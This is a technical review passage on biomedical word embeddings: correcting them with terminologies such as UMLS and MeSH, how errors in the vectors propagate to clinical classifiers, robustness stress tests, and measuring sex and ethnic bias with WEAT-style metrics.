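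The benchmark covers many more uses than the older word lists, but it doesn't test particular medical relations. In many of the pair tasks, GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of a sentence, and the model had to distinguish it from another sentence with a similar BERT vector. These alternatives replaced randomly chosen ones, on which many models had been almost perfect. The harder alternatives are still different sentences rather than copies of the original with "high" changed to "low", so a model could improve on all 51 tasks and still confuse opposites.

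On tasks built from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions, all 17 models had an F1 of 0.39. If one option in four is correct, a program that accepted every option would have a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.40. So the models had probably learned almost nothing that helped them choose the right answer.

### Adding knowledge from a terminology

In the SNOMED CT test, the best vectors for hard synonyms came from fastText trained on PubMed and MeSH, the terminology librarians use to index PubMed articles. They outperformed the best vectors trained on text alone by only about one to three percentage points, but the result suggests that curated knowledge can correct some of the errors in vectors learned from text.

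Retrofitting applies such knowledge after training. It pulls the vectors of linked terms toward each other while keeping each vector near its original position, which preserves most of the information learned from text. The counter-fitting method described earlier also pushes the vectors of opposites apart. *Improved Biomedical Word Embeddings in the Transformer Era* (Noh and Kavuluru, 2020) reports that an earlier team reached a correlation of 0.69 on the UMNSRS similarity list by retrofitting with UMLS links, compared with 0.57 for ordinary word2vec. The retrofitted score leaves out 40 of the 566 pairs. The most helpful links were those labeled "other relationship" and "related and possibly synonymous". These are among the vaguest labels in the UMLS, so the gain probably comes more from capturing general relatedness better than from capturing specific medical relations.

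Other methods add the terminology during training. In *AWE-CM Vectors*, Boag and Kané (2017) extended skip-gram this way. They generated 2.7 billion pairs of neighboring words from MIMIC-III and added 266 million pairs that each link a word to an associated UMLS concept. Two words that belong to the same concept then share a context even if they never appear near the same words in the notes.

With the same software, the added pairs raised the correlation on MayoSRS from 0.32 to 0.37. On the 29 pairs of MiniMayoSRS, it rose from 0.50 to 0.51 for physicians' ratings and from 0.49 to 0.51 for coders'. Differences this small on 29 pairs are well within chance. The standard word2vec program, run on the same notes without any concepts, scored higher than AWE-CM on two of the three sets of ratings. The choice of software therefore mattered at least as much as adding medical knowledge.

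To build BERT-CRel, Noh and Kavuluru first inserted a MeSH code after each mention of a concept in PubMed text and trained fastText on the result, which gave words and codes vectors in the same space. They then trained a small BERT-type network to distinguish related pairs of codes from random pairs, adjusting the vectors in the process. Two codes counted as related if librarians had assigned both to the same article, or if they were at most two steps apart in the MeSH hierarchy. More than 8.7 million training pairs, including random ones, came from articles and fewer than 400,000 came from MeSH itself, so much of the information added by this training was another form of co-occurrence.

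The adjustment raised correlations with expert ratings by about 2.5% on average. The improvement over the best earlier methods was statistically significant on only two of eight sets of ratings, MayoSRS and a list of 36 pairs. The researchers also chose the final version of their vectors by its score on the UMNSRS similarity list, so the result on that list is somewhat inflated. In a more practical test, a program had to match 21,505 phrases from articles to the right MeSH code. With the word and code vectors combined, the adjustment increased the share of correct first choices from 44% to 47%.

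The vectors' nearest neighbors show that the method fixed some problems but not others. For "dyspnea", they correctly include "dyspnoea" and "breathlessness". For "low blood pressure", the adjustment brought "high" into the five nearest neighbors. For "NO", the abbreviation for nitric oxide, the nearest words were "significant", "any", "did" and "not", because the software treated it as the ordinary word "no". The MeSH code for nitric oxide had sensible neighbors, so separate concept vectors help if a program can first identify the concept.

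### How KEEP balances a hierarchy against patient records

*KEEP* (Elhussein, Meddeb and colleagues, 2025) expresses the compromise between curated knowledge and data as a formula. It produces vectors for diagnosis codes rather than words. The method begins with a hierarchy of "is a" links, such as "type 2 diabetes is a diabetes mellitus". Software takes random walks along these links and trains skip-gram on them, treating each walk as a sentence. Codes near each other in the hierarchy get similar vectors before the software uses any patient records.

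These vectors are the starting point for training GloVe on patient records. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\left(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{w}}_j+b_i+\tilde b_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2+\lambda\sum_i\left\|\mathbf{w}_i-\mathbf{w}_i^{0}\right\|^2$$

Xᵢⱼ is the number of patients who have both diagnoses, and *f* limits the influence of very common pairs. The vectors **w**ᵢ and **w̃**ⱼ represent the two codes, and *b*ᵢ and *b̃*ⱼ are GloVe's corrections for how common each code is. The first sum is the ordinary GloVe objective, which fits the vectors to the records. The second sum, weighted by λ, penalizes moving a code away from **w**ᵢ⁰, its position according to the hierarchy.

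The penalty affects rare codes most. In a simplified case with one number per code, if the penalty counts as much as ten observations, a diagnosis with two observations moves 2/12, or a sixth, of the way from its place in the hierarchy to the place estimated from the records. A diagnosis with 990 observations moves 99% of the way. This is sensible because a handful of patients is weak evidence. Elhussein and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and suggest a higher value for hospitals with few records.

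KEEP was trained on data from about 500,000 people in UK Biobank, a British research database. Training took less than two hours on a single graphics processor. The embeddings were then tested on eight diagnoses to see whether each one's known synonyms, subtypes, complications and accompanying diseases were closer to it than 95% of random diagnoses were. The table gives the percentage that passed.

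| Diagnosis | Hierarchy only | Records only (GloVe) | KEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 61 | 54 | 78 |
| Obesity | 9 | 64 | 93 |
| Premature rupture of membranes | 62 | 76 | 57 |
| Kidney transplant rejection | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Schizophrenia | 31 | 86 | 69 |
| Respiratory tumor | 34 | 68 | 68 |
| Type 1 diabetes | 27 | 82 | 93 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 15 | 69 | 79 |

KEEP recovered an average of 76% of the relations across the eight diagnoses, compared with 71% for vectors from the records alone and 36% for vectors from the hierarchy alone. The test is partly circular, since some of the subtypes it counts as correct come from the kind of hierarchy that KEEP learned from. But circularity can't explain most of KEEP's score, because vectors from the hierarchy alone did badly.

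The researchers also used the vectors to predict complications and readmissions, scoring each model from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding more true cases with fewer false alarms. KEEP came first or tied for first on seven of eight outcomes. For blood-vessel complications of type 2 diabetes, it scored 0.28, compared with 0.20 for the hierarchy and 0.13 for the records. For heart attack in patients with angina, all three scored 0.22. KEEP also beat three medical language models on most outcomes, but those were small, older models that received only diagnosis names and had no training on the task.

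### The limits of correction

A terminology can correct only the relations it contains. KEEP uses no links between diseases and their causes or treatments, and the hierarchy alone recovered just 9% of the relations of obesity. Type 2 diabetes, for example, often accompanies obesity but isn't a kind of obesity. Coverage of concepts is also incomplete. When Schulz and colleagues translated the 3,630 pairs of EHR-RelB into UMLS concepts, they lost 405, partly because some codes exist only in the British edition of SNOMED CT. In the text that Noh and Kavuluru used, software had marked mentions of only 9,477 of the 29,915 MeSH headings. For the rest, the first stage of training used little more than a short definition.

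Some links in a terminology are also unsafe to treat as synonyms. In the SNOMED CT test, the weakest samples paired retired concepts with their replacements, and doctors rejected about 30% of these supposed matches. One such pair was "abortion in first trimester" and "induced termination of pregnancy". In medical usage, "abortion" can also mean a miscarriage, so moving these two vectors closer together would create an unjustified association that the training text might not have produced.

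Correction can also remove real patterns. With KEEP, the share of known relations recovered fell from 86% to 69% for schizophrenia and from 76% to 57% for premature rupture of membranes, because the hierarchy weakened associations that were present in the records. The average gain does not show these losses, so a hospital that studies one disease would need to check the results for that disease separately.

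The hardest problem is that representing medical relations as closeness can put two conditions near each other without any medical reason. For example, ibuprofen treats headache and can cause stomach ulcers. If a program moves ibuprofen's vector close to the vectors for both conditions, those two vectors also end up close to each other, because the distance between them can't exceed the sum of their distances from ibuprofen.

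Training on a hierarchy can also draw opposites together, because they often share a parent. MeSH lists both hyperglycemia and hypoglycemia under "glucose metabolism disorders". They are two steps apart, so BERT-CRel's rule counts them as a related pair and its training tends to move their vectors closer. Counter-fitting could push the vectors apart, but distinguishing "treats" from "causes" requires a program that stores the type and direction of each link, as the UMLS does.

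## How an error in a word vector reaches a classifier's output

How much an error in one word's vector affects a classifier's output depends on the length of the note, the size of the classifier's weights, and whether distinguishing the words in question helped the classifier fit the labeled examples.

### One word in an averaged note

The simplest case is a linear classifier whose input is the average of a note's word vectors. For a note of *n* words with vectors **v**₁ to **v**ₙ, the score and the probability are

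$$s=\mathbf{w}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{v}_i+\beta,\qquad p=\sigma(s)$$

Here **w** is the list of the classifier's weights (not a word vector, as it was in the skip-gram formulas), β is a constant, and σ is the same function as before. If someone replaces word *a* with word *b*, all the other terms stay the same, and the score changes by

$$\Delta s=\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{v}_b-\mathbf{v}_a)}{n},\qquad |\Delta s|\le\frac{\|\mathbf{w}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}_b-\mathbf{v}_a\|}{n}$$

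The limit on the right holds because a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths.

Two word vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have a squared distance of 1 + 1 − 2×0.9 = 0.2, so they are 0.447 apart. If a logistic classifier averages the word vectors in a ten-word note and its weight vector has length 5, replacing one word with the other changes the score by at most 5 × 0.447 / 10 = 0.224. That can raise a probability of 0.50 to at most 0.56. In a 300-word note, the same replacement can raise it to at most 0.502.

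The formula doesn't depend on what the words mean, so the limit is the same for synonyms and opposites. If the words are "hypoglycemia" and "hyperglycemia", the output should change a great deal, but it hardly changes. Other words in the note may make up for this. For example, a doctor who writes "hypoglycemia" often also writes "dextrose", which also affects the score. The error matters most in short notes and in notes where only one word provides evidence.

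Some programs weight words unequally. In *Comparing neural language models for medical concept representation and patient trajectory prediction*, Bornet, Proios and colleagues represent a hospital stay by a weighted average of the vectors of its codes, and weight each code by the inverse of its frequency in the training data. This keeps routine codes from outweighing informative ones, but gives the most influence to the codes whose vectors are based on the least evidence. In a stay with nine codes that each occur 10,000 times in the training data and one that occurs 100 times, the rare code gets 92% of the weight, compared with 10% in a plain average. Replacing it with an equally rare code at a cosine similarity of 0.9 could change the score by up to 2.05, enough to raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.89.

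### What an unseen word inherits

Closeness between vectors also determines how a classifier treats words absent from its labeled notes. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to find patients who need sugar, and "hypoglycemia" is the only informative word in the labeled notes. Training will point the weights roughly in the direction of that word's vector. If the weights are exactly five times the vector, "hypoglycemia" adds 5 × 1 / 10 = 0.5 to the score of a ten-word note, which raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62. Any other word adds 0.5 times its cosine similarity to "hypoglycemia", so an unseen word with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.45 and raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.61.

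This inheritance makes up for scarce labels when the unseen word is a synonym, but it also happens when the word is an opposite. In the earlier blood sugar example, which used invented counts, "hyperglycemia" had a cosine similarity of 0.89 to "hypoglycemia", and "low blood sugar" had 0.68. With those vectors, "hyperglycemia" would add about 0.45 to the score and "low blood sugar" only 0.34. The classifier would therefore rate a patient with too much sugar as more in need of sugar than a patient whose doctor wrote "low blood sugar".

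The same principle applies to real labeled notes, which contain many informative words. When training starts from **w** = 0, standard methods make **w** a weighted sum of the training notes' vectors, with positive coefficients for notes that have the label and negative coefficients for notes that don't. An unseen word's score therefore depends entirely on which of those notes its vector resembles.

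### When training repairs the error

If both words occur in the labeled notes with different labels, the classifier can learn to separate them, but it needs large weights to do so. For "hypoglycemia" to add 1 to the score of a ten-word note and "hyperglycemia" to subtract 1, the weight vector must have a length of at least 2 × 10 / 0.447, or about 45. For two words with a cosine similarity of 0, a length of 14 is enough. Most training procedures penalize the squared length of the weights to prevent the classifier from fitting chance patterns, so the penalty for separating the close pair is ten times as high. The gain in accuracy outweighs this penalty when there are thousands of labeled notes, but it may not when there are only a hundred.

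Fine-tuning offers another way out, because it moves the vectors themselves. For a note whose correct label is *y* (1 or 0), one training step changes the vector of each word in the note by

$$-\eta\,(p-y)\,\frac{\mathbf{w}}{n}$$

where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the other values as before, a step is at most 0.05 long, so covering a distance of 0.447 takes at least nine steps. A word that occurs in a single labeled note gets one step each time training passes through the data. The steps also shrink as *p* approaches *y*. Once the other words in a note are enough to classify it correctly, there is little pressure to correct the vector of the misplaced word.

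More complex classifiers can compensate for more errors in word vectors. A network with several layers can turn a small difference between two vectors into a large one, and an LSTM can use the words before and after an unclear term. Neither can recover a distinction missing from the input, such as the one between the two meanings of "MR" when both share a static vector and the rest of the note doesn't show which is meant.

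The limit derived above does not apply to contextual encoders, because changing one word can alter the vectors of all the others. These encoders can therefore respond strongly to a single "not", but also to a single misspelling.

### Errors that the test set shares

Training removes only errors that lower the score on labeled examples. If a wrong association gives the right answer in both the training notes and the test notes, the usual procedure will not reveal it.

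In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) measured this for a contextual encoder that labels PubMed articles by type, such as "randomized controlled trial" or "case report". The labels describe how researchers did a study, so the study's subject shouldn't matter. But the encoder missed a randomized trial of two anesthetics for cataract surgery, giving the correct label a probability of only 0.452. The text contained "randomized" and "prospective", but an analysis of each word's influence on the result showed that terms for the subject had diluted their effect.

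The researchers then altered all 33,205 test articles. They replaced every drug, disease, body part, gene, place and bodily function that their software recognized with a different one of the same kind. They also deleted, inserted or swapped some words at random. A randomized trial of another drug is still a randomized trial, so the correct labels stayed the same.

They also tried two remedies. In masking, they replaced the subject terms in half of the training articles with generic markers such as "disorder". In adversarial training, they trained a second classifier to predict an article's subject from its vector, and trained the encoder to make that prediction harder.

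| Training method | F1, original articles | F1, altered articles | Correct labels lost after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.4% |
| Masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.3% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.9% |

On the original articles, the standard and masked models had the same score, so a developer who tested only on those articles would have no reason to prefer either. An overall score can also hide a gap between patient groups. Masking helped most with randomized trials, where it cut the loss in F1 from 0.192 to 0.101. Adversarial training alone did almost nothing to protect correct labels.

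Shortcuts probably don't explain all of the damage. The alterations produced strange sentences, in one case turning "colorectal cancer" into a stage IV tumor of the dome of the bladder, and the random deletions could remove the words that identify a study's design. Masking wouldn't be expected to help much against deleted words, though, so its benefit suggests that the standard model did rely partly on the subject. But masking every training article instead of half lowered F1 on both the original and the altered test.

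### The 2021 stress test of biomedical embeddings

The most direct test of how different kinds of embedding cope with altered words comes from Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2021), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings*. The task was to find the names of chemicals and diseases in PubMed abstracts. The researchers used three public collections, one of which has separate labels for chemicals and diseases, so there were four tests in all. They altered the test sentences in three ways:

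- **Keyboard typos:** in each medical word, they replaced one random letter with a neighboring key, so "acid" became "avid".
- **Swapped letters:** in each medical word, they exchanged two adjacent letters, so "acid" became "aicd".
- **Synonyms:** they replaced names of chemicals and diseases with the most similar or related term in the UMLS, so "alpha-tocopherol" became "vitamin E".

The researchers tested nine models from three families. Three used static word2vec vectors, trained on PubMed, chemical patents or general text. Three used ELMo, which builds its vectors from the letters of each word, trained on the same three kinds of text. The last three were BERT, BioBERT and BlueBERT, another BERT model trained on PubMed abstracts. They fine-tuned the BERT models and fed the other vectors to an LSTM. They trained every model ten times with different random starting values.

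In a further experiment, they added altered sentences to the training data of the six biomedical and chemical models. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the four tests. Where it gives two scores, the first is from normal training and the second is from training that included the same kind of alteration.

| Model | Original text | Keyboard typos | Swapped letters | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
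| BioBERT | 0.90 | 0.56 → 0.83 | 0.60 → 0.86 | 0.62 → 0.88 |
| BlueBERT | 0.83 | 0.44 → 0.74 | 0.54 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.82 |
| BERT (general) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| ELMo (PubMed) | 0.89 | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.86 |
| ELMo (patents) | 0.87 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.63 → 0.79 | 0.61 → 0.84 |
| ELMo (general) | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| word2vec (PubMed) | 0.83 | 0.22 → 0.45 | 0.23 → 0.58 | 0.56 → 0.83 |
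| word2vec (patents) | 0.82 | 0.22 → 0.45 | 0.21 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 0.82 |
| word2vec (general) | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

On the original text, word2vec trained on PubMed scored only seven points below BioBERT. With misspellings it lost nearly three-quarters of its score, because most misspelled words have no vector. Before the extra training, the two specialized ELMo models performed much better than the BERT models on keyboard typos, probably because they work from letters. The results are therefore less clear-cut than Araujo and colleagues' conclusion that BERT models are generally the best prepared for such alterations. BioBERT's most common mistake on misspelled text was to treat the first word of a name as an ordinary word.

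The synonym results are more informative about wrong associations, because most of the replacement words were correctly spelled and many had vectors. Performance fell far more for diseases than for chemicals. In the collection that labels both, BioBERT's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.37 for diseases and from 0.94 to 0.77 for chemicals. Araujo and colleagues point out that a chemical's substitute often contains the original name ("morphine" became "morphine sulfate"), whereas a disease's substitute may share no words with it ("arrhythmia" became "heart conduction disorder"). Some of the "synonyms" were only related terms, which is a weakness of the method. An arrhythmia, for example, is an abnormal heart rhythm and need not come from a conduction disorder.

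Training on altered text clearly helped models handle it, and usually did little harm to their performance on the original text. With synonyms, the average performance loss across models shrank from 31% to under 1%. However, the same software and terminology produced the alterations for both training and testing, so a model could have learned the particular substitutes that the UMLS supplies without getting better at synonyms in general. Even after training on misspellings, word2vec performed far worse on them than the other models did.

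The misspelling test also altered more than a third of all the words, far more than are misspelled in ordinary clinical text. The scores show which models are fragile, but they don't predict how many names a hospital's system would miss. A model would also lose no points for confusing "hypoglycemia" with "hyperglycemia", because the task counts both simply as diseases.

### Robustness tests of language models

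Most robustness tests from 2025 and 2026 examine whole language models, which show some of the same weaknesses. *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026) reports a test on 500 clinical scenarios, altered in three ways. The first alteration reordered sections of the case and abbreviated the doses. The second hid 30% of laboratory results, other diseases and other drugs, and the third replaced clear names of drugs and conditions with ambiguous abbreviations of the kind a hospital might use. With all three combined, the safety score of the paper's own method fell by 6.6 percentage points to 84.2%, while the score of a system that relied on embedding-based search for its facts fell by 9.4 points. Ambiguous abbreviations did more damage to every method than either of the other alterations. The "MR" problem therefore persists, in a milder form, in systems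 that no longer use static vectors.

*CLINIC* (2025) tests language models on medical questions in several languages, with small, plausible changes to the wording. Small models were the least stable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model, did best. The benchmark scores each model by how similar its answers to the original and changed questions are. If it measures that similarity with embeddings, the score could miss an answer in which one word has been replaced by its opposite.

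### Do better vectors make better classifiers?

Developers often use intrinsic tests, such as agreement with expert ratings, to choose between sets of vectors, because the tests take minutes and need no labeled notes. This makes sense only if vectors that do well on these tests also do well as classifier features.

For general English, the best-known evidence suggests that word vectors' scores on lists of rated word pairs often don't predict their performance in other tasks. In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016) trained skip-gram nine times on the same 3.8 billion words, changing only the context window, from 1 word on each side to 30. They compared the vectors' scores on the rating lists with their performance in three labeling tasks (finding names, finding phrases and identifying parts of speech). They kept the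 vectors frozen so that fine-tuning couldn't hide the differences. The table shows two of the rating lists and all three tasks.

| Window | WordSim-353 (correlation) | SimLex-999 (correlation) | Names (F1) | Phrases (F1) | Parts of speech (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.852 | 0.914 | 0.969 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.848 | 0.905 | 0.967 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.953 |

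Wider context windows improved scores on WordSim-353 but worsened performance on every task. On six of the eight word lists with reported results, the vectors' scores put them in roughly the reverse of their order on the tasks. The exception was SimLex-999, whose scores had rank correlations of 0.85 to 1.00 with task performance. Its raters scored only similarity, so a related pair like "film" and "cinema" gets a low rating. Most of the other lists also give high ratings to related words, and wide windows move the vectors of related words closer together.

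The study varied only one setting, and all three tasks depend heavily on a word's grammatical role, which narrow windows capture best. A task that depends on a note's subject might well favor wide windows. Chiu and colleagues nevertheless report a similar effect for biomedical vectors in a companion study, and their advice has lasted. The paper on *CSpace*, a recent set of biomedical concept embeddings, still associates windows above 15 words with intrinsic tests and windows of about 5 with downstream tasks.

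*Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (2016) proposes an intrinsic test that compares the numbers in word vectors with features that experts have recorded in linguistic databases. Its score followed downstream performance more closely than word-similarity ratings did. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) cites later successes of this kind but calls the design of such tests an open problem.

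Few researchers in medicine had checked whether intrinsic scores predict performance on downstream tasks. *BioConceptVec* (2019) introduced concept embeddings trained on the biomedical literature, and its journal version lists eight earlier studies of concept embeddings, only one of which had tried its vectors on a downstream task. *BioConceptVec*'s vectors did up to 10% better than earlier ones on intrinsic tests of about 18 million items, and the paper also tested them on predicting interactions between proteins and between drugs. This is better evidence than similarity scores alone, but good results for one new set of vectors can't establish that intrinsic scores predict task performance. Researchers would need to rank several sets on both kinds of test.

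Bornet and colleagues compared word2vec, fastText and GloVe by training them on 431,231 hospital stays, each represented as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, procedures, drugs and abnormal laboratory results. FastText's vectors formed groups that agreed best with the official classifications, with similarity scores of 0.80 to 0.92, but word2vec and GloVe tended to be better at predicting death, readmission and length of stay. FastText's advantage in matching the classifications has little to do with patients. It builds vectors from fragments of the codes, and related codes often begin with the same characters (E10 and E11 are both types of diabetes), so its vectors automatically reproduce part of the classification.

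A smaller study found more agreement between similarity scores and task accuracy. Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain*, compared skip-gram, GloVe and two modified versions of each. One set of vectors ranked first on both measures and another ranked last on both. Correlations with the UMNSRS similarity list ranged from 0.44 to 0.60, but average accuracy on three tasks using posts from patient forums ranged only from 70.4% to 71.7%, a difference that hardly matters in practice. The set that ranked last overall was still second best at identifying which of nine digestive conditions a patient's question was about. As in the Mayo Clinic comparison, no set was best on every task.

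The formula for the linear classifier helps explain why the two kinds of test diverge. The score depends only on how far each vector extends along **w**, so an error at right angles to **w** does no harm, but even a small error along **w** can change the result. A rating list, by contrast, gives every word pair equal weight. *Utility of General and Specific Word Embeddings for Classifying Translational Stages* (2017) gives the example of words for emotions, which lie close together in many embeddings. This closeness would hurt a program that has to distinguish happy reviews from angry ones but make no difference to most other programs.

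An average score over all of medicine can also hide weak areas. Nunez and Carenini (2019), in *Comparing the Intrinsic Performance of Clinical Concept Embeddings by Their Field*, applied four intrinsic tests to the cui2vec vectors, one field of medicine at a time. Vectors for cancers, mental disorders and circulatory diseases scored better than average on two of the tests, while those for skin and musculoskeletal diseases scored worse on two. The researchers suggest that drugs that suppress the immune system blur the boundaries of the weaker fields because doctors prescribe them for so many different diseases. They left it to later work to test whether classifiers for skin disease also make more errors.

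A more direct check would be to replace a clinical term in labeled notes with its opposite and see whether the classifier's output changes as it should. Araujo et al. and Ming et al. instead replaced terms in ways that should have left the output unchanged. A classifier that treats "hypoglycemia" and "hyperglycemia" as the same word would easily pass such a test.

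## Associations with patient groups and unequal error rates

Medical terms can also be close to words for groups of patients. In vectors trained on clinical text, "ovarian cancer" should be closer to "she" than to "he", because the disease affects women. Other terms are closer to words for one sex or ethnic group because of who came to the hospital, how doctors diagnosed them or what staff wrote in their notes. Both kinds of association look the same in the vectors, since training depends only on the contexts in which words occur.

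In *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*, Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2021) call an association between a disease and a sex "accurate" if the disease is more common in that sex, and "conflicting" if medical statistics don't support it. Developers of a diagnostic program may want to keep the accurate associations. But the distinction is hard to apply where the statistics are in doubt. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, for example, but part of the difference may come from how men and women express distress and how doctors interpret it.

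A well-supported association can also mislead in individual cases. Forecasts for the United States in 2021 were about 280,000 breast cancer cases in women and 2,000 in men. A vector that associates the disease with women helps with nearly all of these patients but may harm the few who are men.

### Measuring a lean toward one sex

A common measure, direct bias, starts from pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man". Software subtracts one vector in each pair from the other and finds the direction **g** that the differences have in common. The score for a list of *N* medical terms is their average absolute cosine similarity with that direction:

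$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{w}\left|\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{g})\right|$$

Sogancioglu and colleagues applied it to BioWordVec, a set of fastText vectors, and to Clinical BERT. Both were trained on text that included the MIMIC-III notes.

| Terms | BioWordVec | Clinical BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Sexually transmitted diseases | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Personality traits | 0.05 | 0.03 |

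The researchers concluded that BioWordVec is more biased than Clinical BERT, with an overall average of 0.06 against 0.03. Unbiased vectors could give the same result, because a random vector of *d* numbers has an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(π*d*)) with any fixed direction. That is 0.056 for BioWordVec's 200 numbers and 0.029 for Clinical BERT's 768. Real word vectors aren't random, but without scores for neutral words, the averages don't show that either model is biased. In a follow-up, *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction*, Sogancioglu and Kaya (2022) also warn that scores for static and contextual embeddings are not directly comparable.

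The signed scores for single terms are more informative. Depression was associated more with men in Clinical BERT (−0.11) and was almost neutral in BioWordVec (−0.01), although women receive the diagnosis more often. Antisocial personality disorder, which is more common in men, was associated more with women in both models (0.10 and 0.19). So was schizophrenia (0.04 and 0.06), which affects both sexes about equally, but scores that small could easily be due to chance.

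General-purpose vectors have similar problems. Straw and Callison-Burch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models*, found that GloVe and word2vec associate psychiatric terms with religion, race, gender, nationality, sexuality and age. They also reviewed 52 papers on language processing in mental health, only two of which included checks of their models for such associations.

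### The word embedding association test

The word embedding association test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a test of statistical significance. It uses two sets of target terms, *X* and *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. For each target term *w*, it computes how much closer the term is to *A* than to *B*:

$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{a})-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{b})$$

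The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{SD}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

Suppose *A* contains words for men and *B* words for women, and *s* is 0.20 for prostate cancer, 0.10 for testicular cancer, −0.10 for ovarian cancer and −0.20 for breast cancer. The first two values average 0.15 and the last two average −0.15. Dividing the difference, 0.30, by the standard deviation of all four values, 0.158, gives an effect size of 1.9, close to the maximum of 2.

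To get a p-value, the test divides the same terms into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed. Four diseases allow only six divisions, so even this strong association has a p-value of 1/6, or 0.17. With six diseases in each set, there are 924 divisions, enough to detect a real effect.

WEAT can compare only two groups at a time, which is awkward for ethnicity because there are usually more than two groups to compare. An extension, SD-WEAT, pools all the attribute words and runs 100 tests, each on four words drawn from the pool and split into two pairs. Its score is the standard deviation of the 100 effect sizes. If the diseases are associated with sex, a draw that sets "he" and "man" against "she" and "woman" gives a large effect in one direction, and the reverse draw gives a large effect in the other, so the score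 is high. The score doesn't show which group a disease is close to.

Gray and Wu (2025), of the US Food and Drug Administration, built seven benchmarks for SD-WEAT in *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models*. Four pair words for men and women with medical terms: conditions at least 99 times as common in one sex as in the other, conditions at least three times as common, conditions with a ratio of 1.25 or less, and drug side effects. Two cover ethnicity, one using inherited diseases of Finnish and Ashkenazi Jewish people and the other using conditions whose rates differ between Black, Hispanic and white Americans. The last is a control that pairs sex-linked conditions with ethnic terms.

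The table shows the scores of all six models on four of the benchmarks. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Model | Sex ratio 99:1 or more | Sex ratio 3:1 or more | Sex ratio 1.25:1 or less | Black, Hispanic and white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.90* | 0.83* | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BERT | 0.54 | 0.56* | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| LegalBERT (legal text) | 0.40* | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.66* |
| BioBERT | 0.73* | 0.61* | 0.56 | 0.87* |
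| GPT-2 | 0.45* | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| BioGPT (biomedical text) | 0.91* | 0.60* | 0.45* | 0.82 |

As many users would want, BioBERT associated sex-linked conditions with the right words and showed no significant association for the balanced ones. BioGPT's score was also significant on balanced conditions such as meningitis and hemorrhoids, where there is no medical reason for an association. This is weak evidence of a problem, because the score is the lowest in its column and about two of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark would be significant by chance. Gray and Wu attribute GPT-2's significant score on side effects to noise.

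They also added neutral words such as "rock" and "sky" to the pool. With BioBERT, the words for men and women had some of the largest effects for sex-linked conditions. For balanced conditions, these words didn't stand out, and the strongest association was with "book", perhaps because some of the diseases often appear in book titles.

Gray and Wu let medical staff decide which associations to keep. A high score on the first benchmark suits a program that should recognize ovarian cancer as a women's disease, but someone worried about missing breast cancer in men would prefer a low score.

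### Filling in the blank

A contextual model can also reveal its associations by completing a sentence. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, took SciBERT, a BERT model trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on the MIMIC-III notes. They then gave both versions sentences such as "this is a 82 yo [blank] with a discharge diagnosis of htn" (hypertension, or high blood pressure) and recorded the probability of words for men and women in the blank. The log probability bias score is

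$$\log\frac{p}{p_{\text{prior}}}$$

where *p* is the probability of the word given the condition and *p*ₚᵣᵢₒᵣ is its probability before the condition is taken into account. If naming the condition raises the probability of "man" from 0.50 to 0.60, the score for "man" is log 1.2, or 0.18.

| Topic | SciBERT, men | SciBERT, women | After MIMIC-III, men | After MIMIC-III, women | Share of men among patients with the condition |
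|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | −0.40 | 55.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.21 | −0.87 | 56.3% |
| HIV | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.62 | −1.25 | 64.6% |
| Mental illness | −0.41 | −0.16 | 0.08 | −0.26 | 48.4% |

Scores for men and women differed significantly on two of eight topics before the extra training and on seven after it. After the training, naming hypertension multiplied the odds of a male word over a female one by about 2.3. Hypertension is about equally common in American men and women, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the model learned an unwanted association from notes that cover more men than women with hypertension.

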